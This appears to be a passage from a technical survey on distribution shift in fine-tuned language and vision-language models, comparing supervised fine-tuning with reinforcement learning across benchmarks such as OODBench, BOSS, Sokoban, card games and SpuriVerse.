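Fine-tuning can distort a language model's pretrained features, as it can CLIP's, but the resulting drop in performance under distribution shift is harder to define. When a model is trained on much of the web, few people outside the company that built it can check whether a given question is new to it.

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore define OOD data by what an image shows. In *OODBench*, their benchmark for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, an object is OOD if it has little to do with the main scene or has an unusual form. They used several contrastive models, the family that includes CLIP, to score how well each object's name matched its image. Objects that all of these models flagged form a hard set, and objects on which the models disagreed form an easier one. After human checks and random downsampling,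 the benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, and all ten models tested struggled with it. The paper reports negligible overlap with the training data of open models. However, this selection favours objects that are small or hard to see, so low accuracy may partly reflect difficulty rather than unfamiliarity.

### A test for each kind of shift

Defining the shift relative to the fine-tuning data is simpler. The tester fine-tunes a model on one version of a task, then tests it on a version that differs in a specific way. The tester compares its score with the starting model's score, which measures how much pretraining already covers. The table gives an example of each kind of change.

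| What changes | Fine-tuning data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Card game where jack, queen and king count as 10 | They count as 11, 12 and 13 |
| Problem size | Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, on a 6×6 grid with one box | A 10×10 grid with two boxes |
| Domain | Mathematics problems | Science, planning and other reasoning tasks |
| Wording | Sokoban with moves called up, down, left and right | The same puzzle with moves called A, B, C and D |
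| Appearance | Images of black playing cards | Images of red playing cards |

### BOSS and the older robustness methods

An earlier benchmark, BOSS (Yuan et al., 2023), covers five language tasks, including sentiment analysis and question answering, each with one ID dataset and three OOD datasets, according to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). Yuan and colleagues tested five established robustness methods and found no significant improvement over plain fine-tuning, similar to the DomainBed results for images. Another survey, *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024), notes that models with better ID performance on BOSS also tended to be more robust.

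Yuan and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned for one task beat large language models on ID data, while large language models given a few examples in the prompt did better on OOD data. The models in that comparison are now several generations old. More recent work on fine-tuning has focused on whether to use supervised examples or reinforcement learning.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

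Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. For a question $x$ with example answer $y^*$, the loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to that answer. SFT is therefore empirical risk minimization (ERM), usually with Adam or AdamW.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. This changes both the data and the loss. One common version, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and weights answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, by

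$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight answers are correct and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, correct answers get a weight of 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the rewards are equal, so the question has no effect on training. RL therefore trains mainly on questions of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage to this selection, and filters the supervised data to narrow the gap.

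### New rules and new appearances

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT with RL on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts images. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model combines four card values into an expression that equals 24. In V-IRL, a navigation task, it follows directions through real streets. The new rule in V-IRL replaces compass directions with left and right. After an initial round of SFT, the researchers continued training from the same checkpoint with either RL or more SFT.

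| Test | Starting checkpoint | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, red instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

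In every test, RL improved on the starting checkpoint and SFT did worse than it. Under new rules, RL gained only 3.0 to 11.0 points. In the text version of navigation, RL finished 90.5 points ahead of SFT, but 79.5 of those points came from SFT getting worse.

The figures for new directions count single steps rather than whole routes. With images, RL got 45.0% of steps right under the new rule, but neither method completed more than 1% of routes. The scores for other cities are consistent with 3, 2 and 14 successes on 18 routes, which would mean that SFT's loss there was a single route.

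Chu and colleagues gave SFT and RL the same compute but different data. SFT trained on one expert answer per question, while RL trained on the model's own attempts, with feedback from a checker and chances to retry. Allowing more retries raised RL's OOD gain on the text card game from 0.5 points with one checking step to 6.0 with ten. When the researchers added mistakes and feedback to the SFT data, OOD accuracy still fell, which they take as evidence that SFT itself causes the drop.

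Without SFT first, the model wrote rambling answers that the checker could not score, and RL never improved it. RL also could not rescue a checkpoint that SFT had already overfitted.

*Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that RL also consistently beat SFT in legal translation, and cites an 8-point OOD advantage for RL on medical multiple-choice questions.

### Instructions that never change

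In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of SFT's failure to the wording of the training prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on the card game and on Sokoban. When the test prompt renamed the Sokoban moves, accuracy usually rose briefly during training and then fell to near zero.

In a follow-up test, the prompt asked for moves by number, but only the original words were accepted as correct. The Qwen model scored 93%, so it was still solving the puzzle but ignoring the new names for the moves. Every training prompt had used the same names, so training never rewarded the model for reading that part of the prompt.

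The researchers then gave the moves random names in each training example and varied the card values. Separately, they added written reasoning before each answer. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, with the first column averaged over three naming schemes.

| Training | Sokoban, new move names | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, values of 11 to 13 | Five cards instead of four |
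|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, varied instructions | 88% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, reasoning | 58% | 28% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT, reasoning and varied instructions | 98% | 40% | 89% | 29% |
| RL after brief SFT | 67% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

Varied instructions helped the model apply new rules for the values of face cards, but did not help with harder puzzles, for which it needed reasoning examples. Chu and colleagues' test changes both the card rule and the numbers the model must calculate with. When jack, queen and king all counted as 5, varied instructions alone raised accuracy from 23% to 71%. When they counted as 11 to 13, accuracy stayed at 7%, probably because the model also had to calculate with numbers it had not seen in training.

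SFT with both changes beat RL in every column, but the comparison gave SFT an advantage. Its reasoning examples came from another model already trained with RL on the same tasks, so SFT was partly copying the results of RL. The researchers did not match data or compute, did not report RL results with varied instructions, and chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score across the tests, including the shifted ones. On Llama, RL scored only 43% on ordinary Sokoban, so it had not properly learned the task, but it still beat the best SFT model on five cards, 37% to 23%.

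### Distance from the starting model

A fine-tuned model can also lose skills it had before. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain RL's advantage here by how little it changes the model. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities of the starting model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$ on the new task:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

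Suppose the starting model gives correct answer A with probability 0.5, correct answer B with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer otherwise. Removing the wrong answers while keeping the ratio of A to B gives a model with a divergence of 0.51 from the starting model. Training on examples that always use B also gives a model that is always right, but its divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, RL with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the perfectly accurate model with the smallest divergence.

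Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up objects. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) used the same prompts but different answers. The researchers tried dozens of hyperparameter settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping earlier skills, without matching compute. At similar accuracy on the new task, RL kept earlier skills almost intact, while SFT lost many of them.

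In a small digit experiment, the divergence measured in the opposite direction from the formula, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the method used. The version in the formula explained 93%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

Two further experiments suggest that the training answers affect forgetting more than the algorithm does. SFT forgot less than RL when its labels were the correct ones closest to the starting model. Training only on the model's own correct answers also preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, so RL's penalty on wrong answers does not explain its advantage. All these results concern unrelated skills the model already had, so they do not show that a small divergence from the starting model improves accuracy on a shifted version of the new task.

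### From mathematics to other domains

Short training can make SFT look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, checked solutions. After one epoch, the model improved little outside mathematics. After eight, its accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on coding and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science. During the eight-epoch run, scores on several non-mathematical tests fell before they rose, so an early checkpoint could suggest that SFT does harm.

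Repeating examples also helped. With the same number of steps and batch size, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on science, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. But training on lower-quality solutions reduced coding accuracy to 20.4%, and weaker models gained little or got worse. Training on long reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The gains are relative to the starting model, not to RL.

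Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, made the closest match between SFT and RL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct answer per problem did worse than RL. However, RL had used eight attempts per problem, so the researchers enlarged the SFT dataset in stages:

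- With as many correct answers as RL had produced, about 39,000, SFT came close to RL.
- With as many attempts in total, about 138,000 including wrong ones, SFT matched RL.
- When 10% of those attempts came from a larger model and 90% from the RL-trained one, SFT did better than RL.

The last stage matches the number of attempts and the compute for gradient updates, but not the total compute, because producing most of the answers requires running RL first. The lead is also uncertain. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5, and the best share from the larger model was 50% instead of 10%. Picking the best of several mixtures by test score could produce a lead that small by chance.

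Part of the original gap may come from answer formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, RL scored 45.7% and SFT on the larger model's answers scored 1.1%. Random guessing would give about 10%, so the scoring program probably failed to find most of the SFT model's answers. This test accounts for 3.7 points of the difference in the twelve-task average.

Hou and colleagues suggest that more attempts help because they include rare ways of solving a problem. A language model labelled 138 solution methods in the data, and larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. Models trained on the larger datasets used rare methods more often, and more successfully, on questions outside mathematics.

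### Unseen spurious correlations

Varied data might also teach a model to ignore spurious features it has never met. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a benchmark to test this in vision-language models:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and collected its 11,225 errors.
2. GPT-4o flagged 1,717 of these as likely results of a spurious feature, such as an umbrella suggesting rain on a sunny day. Human reviewers kept 194.
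3. For each one, an image generator made ten images with the feature and ten without it.
4. The researchers kept a case if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in at least one of three models.

This left 124 spurious correlations, each with one real image and ten generated ones, for a total of 1,364 questions. The last step lets in some false positives because each group has only ten images. A model that is right 70% of the time with or without the feature would show a 30-point drop by chance about 11% of the time.

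Fifteen models from 2025 and earlier scored between 15.3% and 37.9% on the real images, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. Every real image is one that GPT-4o got wrong, which makes scores below chance less surprising. The same models scored between 64.0% and 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. On the generated images, scores ranged from 23.4% to 51.5%.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on some of the correlations and tested them on real images of others.

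| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen correlations | Qwen, unseen correlations | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Real images with spurious features | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with spurious features | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

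Fine-tuning on generated images improved performance on unseen correlations by 31.2 points for Llama and 44.0 for Qwen compared with fine-tuning on ordinary questions. It also lowered performance on ordinary questions by 14.4 and 12.6 points, respectively. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to use the whole scene and had previously relied on shortcuts for some of their accuracy.

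Another possible explanation is that the model learned to reject the most obvious answer, which is wrong in every training image with a spurious feature. That would also lower its accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is often right. Training on images in which the same feature sometimes points to the correct answer would help separate the two explanations.

Warning the models about spurious features in the prompt is a useful baseline because it needs no training. It raised accuracy on the full set of real images from 35.5% to 50.0% for Llama and from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

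### Consistency across versions of a question

A model's average accuracy can hide large differences between versions of the same task. The Qwen model that Lin and colleagues trained on reasoning alone solved 80% of Sokoban puzzles when the moves were named by numbers, 73% when they were named by letters, and 22% when the names mixed symbols, numbers and letters. When the training also included varied instructions, the model solved at least 97% under each naming scheme.

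A stricter test counts a question as correct only if the model answers every version of it correctly. Scores can be lower on this test even if rewording doesn't make questions harder. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try will be right on all of five tries only $0.97^5 \approx 86\%$ of the time. To isolate the effect of rewording, a tester can compare the model's consistency across versions with its consistency across the same number of repeats of the original question.
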